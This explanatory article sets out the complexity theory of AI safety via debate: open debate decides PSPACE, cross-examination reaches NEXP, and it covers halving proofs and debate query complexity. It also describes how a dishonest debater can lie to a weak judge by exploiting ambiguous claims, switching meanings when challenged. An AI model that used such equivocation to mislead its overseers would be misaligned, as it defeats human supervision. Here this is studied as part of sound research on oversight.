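# What AI debate can decide under optimal play with a polynomial-time judge

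## The debate game and the complexity classes used to measure it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions too hard for the people who supervise them. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer the same question and argue over their answers in short statements. A weaker judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the debater that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and used complexity classes from theoretical computer science to measure what it can decide. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, gave the debaters unlimited computing power, and worked out which questions the judge gets right if both debaters play perfectly. With an open exchange, these are all the problems in a class called PSPACE. With cross-examination, where the judge questions copies of a debater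 that cannot communicate and have not seen the later debate, the class becomes NEXP.

### The game

People can supply a training signal for most tasks. If a person can do the task, the system can learn by imitating them. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise a good performance, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip, they can score attempts and the system can learn from the scores. Scoring is unreliable when a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and need criticising in turn, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this series of criticisms.

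The board game Go illustrates why debate might be useful. A novice who sees a single move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, cannot tell how good the move is. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two copies play to the end, the novice can count the score and see who won without understanding the moves.

The simplest version of the debate game has these rules:

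1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the record of all the messages) and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

A human judge also needs an instruction, for instance to give the win to whoever said the most useful true thing. Neither debater has to lie, since both may pick the answer they believe. The debate is needed only for training, so someone who later uses the trained system can stop after the second step and take the answer.

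The zero-sum reward trains systems to win arguments, but it also gives each debater an incentive to expose the other, and the method depends on that incentive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but thought this would make matters worse. No one has a definition of honesty to give the judge in advance, so two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

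The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. A debater who changes course loses. If Alice had replied to Bali by switching to Hawaii, for example, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large to show anyone. A debate can be short because it follows one path through the tree, but that path is evidence about the whole tree only if strong players chose it.

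The approach then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they also hope that at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that training by self-play (copies of one system playing each other) can get near the equilibrium, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. Complexity theory can help us understand the equilibrium, but it is much less useful for determining whether training gets there.

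### Optimal play

A debater plays optimally when it uses the strategy that maximises its chance of winning, however much computation that requires. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no" on a yes-or-no question, the judge is a deterministic algorithm, and both debaters see every statement. Then one of them can always force a win. To find out which, we mark every possible complete transcript with the winner the judge would name, then work backwards one statement at a time to the start of the debate. When it is Alice's turn, we mark the position "Alice" if at least one of her possible statements leads to a position marked "Alice", and "Bob" otherwise. We treat Bob's turns the same way with the names exchanged. The mark at the start of the debate is the outcome of optimal play.

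No one could carry this out for any interesting debate. Ten 100-bit statements, each about a dozen characters long, allow 2^1000 different transcripts. More efficient methods exist for particular games, but the definition of optimal play does not depend on having one.

Irving and colleagues state their hopes for the game in terms of Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, instead of optimal play. They use the more general term partly because both debaters speak at once in some variants of the game. The other reason is that a debater of limited capacity cannot work out everything that follows from what it sees, so a game with no hidden information can behave like one with hidden information.

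### Five classes of problem

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions that share a form, such as "Is this number prime?", with one question for each possible input. An algorithm solves the problem if it answers correctly on every input. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions grow much faster than these, so at n = 100, n³ is a million while 2^n is about 10^30.

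**P** is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is testing whether a number is prime. Three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur found a polynomial-time algorithm for this in 2002, some 25 years after others had placed the problem in the larger class NP, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

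**NP** is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the true answer is "no", no certificate passes the check. Sudoku with grids of any size is a familiar example. A completed grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, and an algorithm can quickly check its rows, columns and boxes.

NP guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes." Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map could confirm its length of 855,597 units by adding up the distances. Showing that no shorter tour exists took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine. The question "Is there a tour of at most this length?" is in NP, but nobody knows of a certificate for the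 claim that no shorter tour exists that is short in every case.

The first two classes, P and NP, match the ordinary ways of supervising an AI system. A judge who answers questions directly can decide problems in P, while one who checks an answer supplied by a single powerful system can decide problems in NP. Irving and colleagues pair P with supervised learning and NP with reinforcement learning.

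**PSPACE** is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. An algorithm can reuse memory, so a polynomial limit on memory is less restrictive than the same limit on time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go, on boards of any size with a polynomial limit on the number of turns. A program can try every line of play one after another and store only the current one, so it needs only polynomial memory, though it may run for longer than the age of the universe.

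**EXP** is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, meaning at most 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p. Chess on an n-by-n board is in EXP when the game has no move limit. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, and a program can list them all and work backwards from the checkmates.

**NEXP** is to EXP as NP is to P. A "yes" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a road map with 2^n towns has a route that visits every town exactly once. The map is too large to draw, so a short program describes it by reporting, for any two towns, whether a road joins them. The route is the proof, but a polynomial-time judge could read only a tiny fraction of it.

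Each class lies inside the next:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

An algorithm that can solve a problem unaided can ignore any certificate, which gives the first inclusion and the last. A program with polynomial memory can try every possible certificate for an NP problem, erasing each before it writes the next. A program with m bits of memory has only about 2^m distinct states. If it returned to a state, it would loop forever, so a program with polynomial memory that halts does so within exponential time.

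### Which of the classes are known to differ

The sign ⊆ allows two neighbouring classes to be equal, and no one has proved whether any neighbouring pair in the chain is equal. Mathematicians have proved that some classes further apart differ. The time hierarchy theorem, from 1965, established that algorithms can solve strictly more problems when given sufficiently more time, which implies that P differs from EXP. A version for problems with checkable proofs shows that NP differs from NEXP. Mathematicians have only conjectured that PSPACE differs from NEXP and that P differs from NP.

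Results that AI laboratories announced in late 2026 bear on those questions but do not settle them. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how slow the worst cases must be. In November, both announced proofs that two algebraic relatives of P and NP differ. Neither development decides whether P equals NP, as Eurasia Review explained. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October announcements and raised it to 96% after the November ones.

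Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE. If they are equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer alone every question that an open debate would settle. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule this out, since PSPACE contains NP, but it would not settle whether PSPACE differs from NEXP. NP is known to differ from NEXP, and PSPACE lies between them, so at least one step adds power, either from checking a single answer (NP) to open debate (PSPACE) or from open debate to cross-examination (NEXP). Most complexity theorists expect that both steps do.

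### What it means for debate to decide a class

Debate decides a class of problems if every problem in the class has a polynomial-time judge algorithm under which optimal play gives the right answer to every question of that problem. The number and length of the statements must also be polynomial, or the judge could not read the transcript.

The problem is chosen first, and the judge is then designed for it. A judge for Go, for example, has the rules and the scoring method built in. The same judge must handle every position on every board, so the answers can't be stored in it in advance, but different problems can have different judges. A human judge already has habits, and the theorem does not show that a person can follow the procedure it requires. Applying such a result to people therefore takes a separate argument that they can.

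A debate gives "the right answer" when it is complete and sound. Completeness means that the defender of a true claim has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent says. Soundness means that a false claim can be defeated whoever defends it. If the judge uses randomness, both properties hold with high probability instead of with certainty.

In NP the judge must ensure soundness alone, by rejecting every bad certificate, whereas in a debate the opponent does much of this by exposing false claims. For example, a judge can settle the claim that no tour of Sweden is shorter than Helsgaun's after a single reply. If the claim is false, the opponent can win by showing a shorter tour, and the judge only has to add up distances. If the opponent doesn't show one, the judge accepts the claim. The lack of a counterexample is good evidence only if the opponent would have found a shorter tour had one existed,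 and ruling one out took 85 years of machine time.

So it pays to ask of any theorem about debate whose computing time it limits. There are three candidates:

- *The judge's time.* Some limit is essential, because a judge with enough time could answer the question without help.
- *The honest debater's time.* A limit here makes a theorem harder to prove and more useful. Without one, the theorem establishes that a winning honest strategy exists, and a system that anyone could train may be unable to find it.
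- *The dishonest debater's time.* A limit here makes a theorem easier to prove and less reassuring, since it no longer covers liars with more computing power than the limit allows.

Ideally, an honest strategy would need little compute and still beat a liar of any strength. Self-play instead produces two debaters of about equal ability, and Irving and colleagues rely on that balance, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Their theorem limits the judge to polynomial time but does not limit either debater's computation.

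The theorem is also a worst-case statement about an idealised judge. It covers the hardest questions in a class as well as the typical ones, and it assumes a judge who has limited computing time but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took the theorem to show that, in principle, the judge's weakness need not be the main constraint, and that the limits could instead lie in the debaters' capacity and people's ability to train them.

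## Debate with an open transcript decides PSPACE

Open debates decide every problem in PSPACE and no problem outside it. Both directions of this theorem are easier to follow after considering much shorter debates, with zero, one and then two statements.

### Adding statements one at a time

Let H be the judge's algorithm. It reads the question q and the debaters' statements, and it outputs 1 if Alice, who argues for "yes", has won and 0 if Bob has. The symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all") then describe optimal play. ∃x means that Alice can choose some statement x, and ∀y means that what follows must hold whatever statement y Bob chooses. Irving and colleagues arrange the debates by length:

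| Statements | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ …: H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| polynomially many | the same, with n growing with the length of q | PSPACE |

With no statements, the judge works alone. With one, the statement is the certificate in the definition of NP. The opponent first matters when there are two statements. Suppose the question is whether a long logical formula has an equivalent with at most 50 symbols. Alice writes down a short formula. If there are 100 true-or-false variables, they have 2^100 possible settings, so the judge can't check them all to confirm that the two formulas always agree. But if the formulas disagree on some setting, Bob can name it, and the judge only has to evaluate both formulas there. If they always agree, Bob has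 no such setting to name.

*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a retrospective on the complexity theorist Larry Stockmeyer, traces the longer rows of the table to a question of this kind. In 1972 Albert Meyer and Stockmeyer were trying to classify the problem of recognizing formulas that have no shorter equivalent. The problem did not seem to be in NP, so they defined a series of classes above NP, called the polynomial hierarchy. ΣₙP is its nth level.

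Nobody has proved that each extra statement adds power. If P = NP, extra statements add none as long as their number is fixed. The judge could compute whether Bob has a winning last reply, which makes that reply unnecessary, and then remove the earlier statements one by one in the same way. Each removal may raise the judge's running time to some fixed power. The running time stays polynomial after a fixed number of removals, but it may not if the number grows with the question. So even if P = NP, the judge might be unable to decide the problems in the last row of the table without a debate. Fortnow notes that if the whole hierarchy equals PSPACE, it stops growing at some level k, and k statements would then be enough to decide anything that a polynomial number can.

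### Why open debates stop at PSPACE

A debate with ten 100-bit statements has 2^1000 possible transcripts, which is too many for any computer to ever work backwards through. But doing so would take very little memory, because a program never has to hold more than one transcript at once.

The transcript can be treated as a string of 1,000 bits. The program first runs the judge on the all-zeros transcript and records the winner, then flips the last bit and runs the judge again. These two results determine who wins from the position after 999 bits. If Alice writes the last bit, she wins if either value wins for her, and if Bob writes it, she wins only if both do. The program keeps only that result and moves on to the other value of bit 999. It continues in this way until it has a winner for the empty transcript.

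At any moment the program stores the current transcript, at most one saved result for each of the 1,000 positions, and the judge's working memory. The transcript and saved results take about 2,000 bits. The judge runs for a polynomial number of steps, so it can use only a polynomial amount of memory, and the whole search therefore fits in polynomial memory. PSPACE sets no limit on time, so any problem that an open debate decides is in PSPACE.

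The search depends on an open transcript because, at each turn, the program picks the best continuation for the debater who is speaking, assuming that debater has seen every earlier statement. If some statements were hidden from a debater, it would have to give the same reply in all positions it could not tell apart, and the program could no longer evaluate each position separately. Cross-examination gets beyond PSPACE by limiting what the questioned copies can see.

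The limit on the debate's length matters too. Fortnow's example is checkers on an N-by-N board. If the rules capped the number of turns at some polynomial in N, finding the winner would be PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem would lie in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE could be converted into it in polynomial time. The rules have no such cap, and Robson showed in 1984 that the uncapped game is complete for the larger class EXP. A debate that ran for exponentially many turns, before a judge who remembered only the current position, would decide EXP in the same way.

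### Counting primes by halving

Proving the other direction of the theorem requires a debate for every problem in PSPACE. The same technique works for all of them, and Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the problem of counting primes.

There are eight primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine. The rules make her split the range in half and state a count for each half, and the two counts have to add up to her total. Bob then picks the half that he says is wrong, and Alice must split that half in turn. One way the debate could go is:

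| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 in 1–10 and 5 in 11–20 |
| 11 to 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 11–15 and 2 in 16–20 |
| 11 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 11–13 and 1 in 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14 and 1 at 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | no further split |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5 and gives the win to Bob.

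Alice could not have avoided this by dividing her counts differently. Two correct counts add up to the correct total, so if her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob picks that one. This repeats at every split until a single number is left, and her claim about that number is wrong. If she had claimed eight, she could have given the true count at every split, and the debate would have ended on a number she described correctly, whichever halves Bob chose. Her best strategy is therefore to state the true total at the start.

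The judge checked four sums and tested one number, without learning how many primes any of the ranges contains. For a range up to 2^200, the debate needs 200 splits, so the judge checks 200 sums and tests one number of at most 200 bits. According to Irving and colleagues, the best known algorithm for counting the primes directly takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the range, which is about 2^100 here. Bob still has to count the primes in each half to pick the one whose claimed count is wrong, and in the first round each half contains 2^199 numbers.

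Halving also works for averages and other simple statistics over a large data set, but Irving and colleagues count the number of rounds it takes as a drawback. Even for an average over a million records, the debaters need about 20 splits to reach a single record. They also have to describe each subset in a way the judge can understand.

### Halving a long computation

Suppose a program with 1,000 bits of memory runs for 2^100 steps. At a billion steps a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. Alice claims to know what the memory contains at the end, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice states the contents at the halfway point, after 2^99 steps. Bob says which half of the run contains an error, and Alice states the contents at the midpoint of that half. After 100 splits, they disagree about a single step. The judge runs that step and compares the result with what Alice wrote.

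Alice has made 101 statements of 1,000 bits each, and Bob has written 100 bits, one for each choice of half, so the transcript is about 101,000 bits long. The judge has only kept track of the disputed interval and carried out one step of a 2^100-step computation.

The disputed claim has the form "if the program starts in state s, it is in state t after k steps", where a state is the full contents of the memory together with the program's place in its instructions. Alice names a midpoint state u, which splits the claim into two claims, that the program gets from s to u in k/2 steps and that it gets from u to t in k/2 steps. If the original claim is true, Alice can name the real midpoint, and both new claims are true. If the original claim is false, at least one new claim is false whichever u she names, because if both were true, the program would get from s to t in k steps. Bob can therefore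 pick a false half each round, so the final claim, about one step, is also false.

This covers every problem in PSPACE. A program with m bits of memory that halts does so within about 2^m steps. We can let a program that has halted stay in its final state, so that Alice and Bob always argue about a run of the same length. To defend "yes", Alice claims that the program ends in a state that displays "yes". About m splits narrow the dispute to one step, and each split requires a statement of about m bits from her, so the whole transcript is about m² bits long. For a problem in PSPACE, m is polynomial in the length of the question, and so is m². The judge's task stays easy throughout, which completes the proof.

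Three conditions limit the use of this debate. A whole state has to fit into one statement, a restriction that cross-examination removes. The computation has to be deterministic, because otherwise Alice could choose the random events herself so that each step looks plausible even though the outcome is extremely unlikely. Bob also has to find the false half, which a bounded debater may be unable to do.

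### An older theorem about alternation

Complexity theorists knew this result long before anyone proposed debate for training AI systems. *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer combined work from two 1976 conference papers, studies the alternating machine, an imaginary computer that can branch into several continuations at each step. The machine accepts at an existential branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch only if all of them do. The blog Computational Complexity (2006) describes this as a game in which one player chooses the continuation at existential branches and an opponent chooses at universal ones. The machine accepts when the first player has a winning strategy.

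Chandra and colleagues proved that an ordinary machine with memory T can evaluate an alternating machine that runs for time T, using the kind of search described above. They also proved that an alternating machine can simulate an ordinary machine with memory S in time proportional to S². The alternating machine guesses a midpoint of the computation and checks both halves, a technique from an earlier theorem by Walter Savitch. The same square appears in the length of the transcript. Alternating polynomial time is therefore exactly PSPACE.

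In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker already uses "debate" for a contest between two debaters with unlimited computation before a judge with limited computation, and credits the PSPACE theorem to the alternation papers. Irving and colleagues' proof takes only two lines because it cites a textbook for the link between PSPACE and formulas with alternating ∃ and ∀. Their contribution was to interpret the judge H as a person supervising AI systems.

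PSPACE is also the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve, which connects debate to amplification, the training proposal that Irving and colleagues were studying when they came up with debate. In amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, perhaps by breaking them up further, and the person combines the answers. With enough depth, the two methods decide the same problems, but at small depth debate can do more. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, debate can find the best of a million with two statements. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification has to compare the destinations in something like a knockout tournament, which takes about 20 levels of recursion.

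Bob doesn't need to be skilled for debate to decide PSPACE. Drucker recounts a theorem by Adi Shamir that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which Bob's statements are completely random. If the claim is true, Alice can make the judge accept every time, and if it is false, no strategy of hers works more than half the time. So a judge who can toss coins could decide the same class by questioning Alice alone. Halving doesn't require the judge to toss coins, but it relies on Bob to find the error.

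### How much of the transcript the judge has to read

So far the judge has read every statement, but a person may be unable to follow a long debate as a whole even if each step is clear. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate in which the judge can take in only three consecutive statements at a time. Such a judge can still decide all of PSPACE, as long as each statement has polynomial length.

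Irving and colleagues also give an example of a debate that a judge could follow only one step at a time. The debaters argue about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what the terms mean. If Alice loses that point, she can't move on to another lemma, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling and left open whether people can judge well this way.

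Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the debate is. The judge chooses which bits to read by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n. If the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that always convinces the judge, but if it is false, Bob can only guarantee that the judge rejects with at least some fixed probability. The debaters also have to write their arguments in a redundant format, which makes the debate longer. Drucker reduced this extra length. If a circuit with s gates can judge the original debate, Drucker's version has a length close to s, while the 1995 approach seems to lead to at least s³.

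This count leaves out the question, which the judge may read for free. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) counts those bits as well, and its judge uses no randomness. Alice and Bob debate the value of a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every n-bit input. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1. The judge reads one bit at a time, from the input or the transcript, and can choose each bit based on the earlier ones. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits with which some judge can always reach the right verdict under optimal play. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript.

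### One faulty gate

The central upper bound concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes at most two bits and outputs one, for instance by AND or OR. Its size is the number of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a circuit of size s computes f, then the debate query complexity of f is at most log₂(s) + 3. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in the circuit.
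2. Bob names one gate. He looks for a gate whose value does not follow from the values of its inputs, or names the output gate if Alice gave it the value 1.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then reads the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes three more.

Bob wins if the gate's value is wrong, or if he named the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

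If f is 0 on this input, Alice writes the true value of every gate. The output is then 0, and Bob has no mistake to point to. If f is 1, Alice concedes if she gives the output gate the value 1. If she gives it the value 0, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, because otherwise the output would be the true value of f.

A circuit with four gates illustrates this. It outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Gate 1 computes the OR of the inputs, gate 2 computes their AND, gate 3 negates gate 2, and gate 4 computes the AND of gates 1 and 3. The correct gate values on input 1, 0 are 1, 0, 1, 1. Alice has to defend an output of 0, so she writes 1, 0, 0, 0. Her values for gates 1 and 2 are consistent with the input, and her value for gate 4 is consistent with gates 1 and 3. Only gate 3 is inconsistent, since negating 0 should give 1. Bob names gate 3, and the judge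 sees the mistake. The judge doesn't need a debate for a circuit this small, since it could read both input bits itself.

The saving appears in larger circuits, because the number of queries grows only logarithmically with circuit size. A circuit with a million gates needs about 23 queries, 20 for the gate's number and three for its values. A circuit with a trillion gates needs about 43.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination. Alice commits to all her values in an open transcript, and Bob sees them before he chooses a gate. The cross-examination that gives NEXP is different because it involves questioning isolated copies of a debater.

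Their paper has a second bound, which suits circuits with few layers. The debaters start at the output gate and walk towards the inputs. At an AND gate, Alice points to an input wire that she says carries 0, and at an OR gate, Bob points to an input wire that he says carries 1. The judge reads one bit for each layer, plus the input bit they reach at the end, so the total is the circuit's depth plus 1 queries. An AND of 1,024 bits has a circuit of depth 10, so the walk takes 11 queries and naming a gate takes 13. But for a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the walk takes 1,001 queries and naming a gate takes 23.

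### Logarithmic queries are enough for PSPACE

Problems in PSPACE may have no small circuit, so the circuit bound doesn't apply to them directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply it to the judge instead. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge, who doesn't read the transcript yet. Alice then writes out every gate of the computation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob names a faulty gate. If the judge's circuit has m gates, the new judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. This is at most a constant times log n, because m is polynomial in n.

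The converse also holds, once the class allows for advice. The judge can be a different table for each input length n, and no single algorithm has to generate all the tables. To account for this, the PSPACE algorithm receives an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on n. The resulting class is called PSPACE/poly, and the theorem states that it contains exactly the functions whose debate query complexity is at most a constant times log n.

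The proof of the converse starts by counting the places the judge could ever look at. The judge reads one first bit, then one of two possible second bits, depending on the value of the first, then one of four possible third bits, and so on. With ℓ queries, that makes at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places across all possible debates. If ℓ is a·log₂(n), this is fewer than n^a, a polynomial. We can delete any round that the judge never looks at. If an honest debater needed the opponent's deleted message to choose its next move, it can pretend that the opponent wrote 0, because its strategy wins against any message. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and the judge's table, also of polynomial size, serves as the advice. The memory-saving search from earlier in the section then places the problem in PSPACE/poly.

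Counting the places also gives a lower bound on ℓ. Suppose f depends on all n of its input bits, meaning that for each bit there is some input where flipping that bit changes the value of f. Then every input bit must be among the places that the judge might read, so 2^ℓ − 1 ≥ n and therefore ℓ > log₂(n).

Coin tosses hardly help here, since a judge who may err with probability up to 1/3 still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 queries. Take two inputs that differ in one bit and have different values of f. Suppose Alice argues as she honestly would on the input where f is 0, and Bob argues as he honestly would on the input where f is 1. The same exchange could occur on either input, so a judge who never reads the differing bit sees the same thing in both cases and gets one of them wrong. The constant number of queries that Condon and colleagues achieved is consistent with this bound because it excludes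 reads of the input.

### Does a million-bit input need only 20 queries?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for an input of a million bits the judge needs only around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". That is more than their theorems establish. The logarithm of a million is just under 20, so 20 is what the lower bound gives for a function that depends on every bit. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit:

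| Gates in the judge's circuit, for n = 1,000,000 | Upper bound on queries |
|---|---|
| n (a million) | 23 |
| n² (a trillion) | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |

All of these are a constant times log n, as the theorem requires, but the constant grows with the exponent. A harder problem in PSPACE may well need a larger circuit to judge its debate. Outside PSPACE/poly, the judge can need far more queries. There are 2^(2^n) functions on n bits but far fewer judges that make few queries, so most functions need at least about n − log₂(n) queries, which is nearly a million when n is a million.

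It would be hard to prove that 20 queries are far too few for any particular problem in NP. Suppose someone proved that such a problem has a debate query complexity of at least log₂(n) + 6, or about 26 for a million bits. Debate query complexity is at most log₂(s) + 3, so log₂(s) would have to be at least log₂(n) + 3, and the problem would need circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, so the result would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that every efficiently computable function may have a debate with very few queries, or that the lower bounds may exist and debates offer a new way to look for them.

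Even 63 queries is very few, and the paper takes this as support for using debate to save human time. But each query reads one bit, and the judge in these proofs looks up a gate and checks it against a fixed rule. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how long a person would need to assess an argument in ordinary language.

The work also shifts to the debaters. For the circuit with a trillion gates, Alice writes a trillion bits so that the judge can read only 43. When f has a circuit of manageable size, Alice only has to evaluate it and Bob only has to check her values for a mistake. For harder problems in PSPACE, they first have to play the original debate optimally, which might mean finding the false half of a computation with 2^100 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume unbounded debaters and leave open whether logarithmically many queries are still enough when the debaters'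 computation is limited. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that how to train such debaters is a separate problem.

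## Cross-examination and the NEXP result

Halving a long computation works only if Alice can write down the machine's whole state in one statement. If the state is too large, she has to describe it, and her description may fit many states. In debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that a dishonest debater can exploit this ambiguity by choosing whichever meaning suits the latest challenge (*Writeup*, 2020). Their remedy, cross-examination, extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

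### A claim with two meanings

Their simplest example returns to counting primes. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits her count into three primes up to 5 and two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the split is valid, but the second count is wrong because the only prime in that range is 7. Alice says she meant to include 5 when Bob disputes the count, and to exclude it when he disputes the split.

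More generally, Alice argues that Y is true because X is true and X implies Y. But X is ambiguous, with one meaning that is true but does not imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

If Alice's description has two possible meanings, Bob can ask which one she intends. Asking doesn't work when the judge cannot read enough text to narrow the description down to one meaning, because Alice then always has at least two to choose from. The judge can't penalise ambiguity either, since an honest debater with the same character limit also has to be ambiguous.

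### Why open questions do not find the flaw

In the formal version, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) runs for 2^n steps, and its state is longer than the entire transcript. Alice describes the machine's state at the start (A), halfway through (B) and at the end (C). Her claim that it ends in state C is false.

Bob can cope with the first round. Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one midpoint state follows from A and exactly one leads to C, which is true of a machine whose steps can be undone. Since A does not lead to C, these two states differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for that bit of B. If her answer matches the state that follows from A, then B cannot lead to C, and he challenges the second half. If it matches the state that leads to C, he challenges the first half. (The writeup has the two halves the other way round, which seems to be a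 slip.)

After another round, Alice has given descriptions X, Y and Z of the start, middle and end of the disputed interval, and all three are ambiguous. Exponentially many readings of Y may be consistent with some reading of X, and exponentially many others with some reading of Z, even though no reading of Y is consistent with both.

Asking for bits of Y then doesn't help Bob, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the midpoint states that could follow from X are all the strings with an even number of 1s, and those that could lead to Z are all the strings with an odd number. No string is both, so one half of Alice's claim is false whatever Y is. But the state has more bits than the transcript, so Bob can never ask for all of them, and as long as one bit is left, Alice can complete the string either way. Bob has to challenge one half, and Alice then fills in the remaining bits to make that half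 true.

Bob could expose this trick by asking whether the number of 1s is even. But the states a long computation can reach need not share such a simple property. No scheme of open questions can work for all computations of this kind unless PSPACE equals EXP, because an open debate of polynomial length can decide only problems in PSPACE, whatever the debaters ask each other.

### Questioning copies from an earlier point

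Under the cross-examination rule, a debater may question its opponent about an earlier claim, objection or answer instead of making an argument. A copy of the opponent, taken just after it wrote that text, replies in at most 200 characters. The copy has seen nothing after that point, so it does not know which part of the argument is now under attack. The questioner can ask several copies, for example ten, the same question and choose which reply to quote to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the quoted replies.

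Before objecting to anything in the primes example, Bob asks a copy of Alice what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob can now safely dispute the count, because he can quote this reply if Alice later says she meant to include 5.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater that contradicts itself loses. This assumption may be false in a particular debate, but Barnes and colleagues argue that it does not harm optimal play as long as an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

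With AI systems, making the copy is easy because it only requires running the same model on a shortened transcript. For people, Barnes and colleagues suggest two substitutes. In one, whenever an answer surprises the questioner, the players go back to the earlier round, fix the answer, and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing player could keep going back forever.

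The other substitute uses teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob tailored an answer to later events, Bob's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. If Alice's partner can tell which answer came from Bob's partner, Alice's team wins. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should make the accusation even if it suspects nothing.

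### Committing to an answer or contradicting it

The argument for the rule is that Alice's copies either answer consistently or they don't, and Bob can win in both cases.

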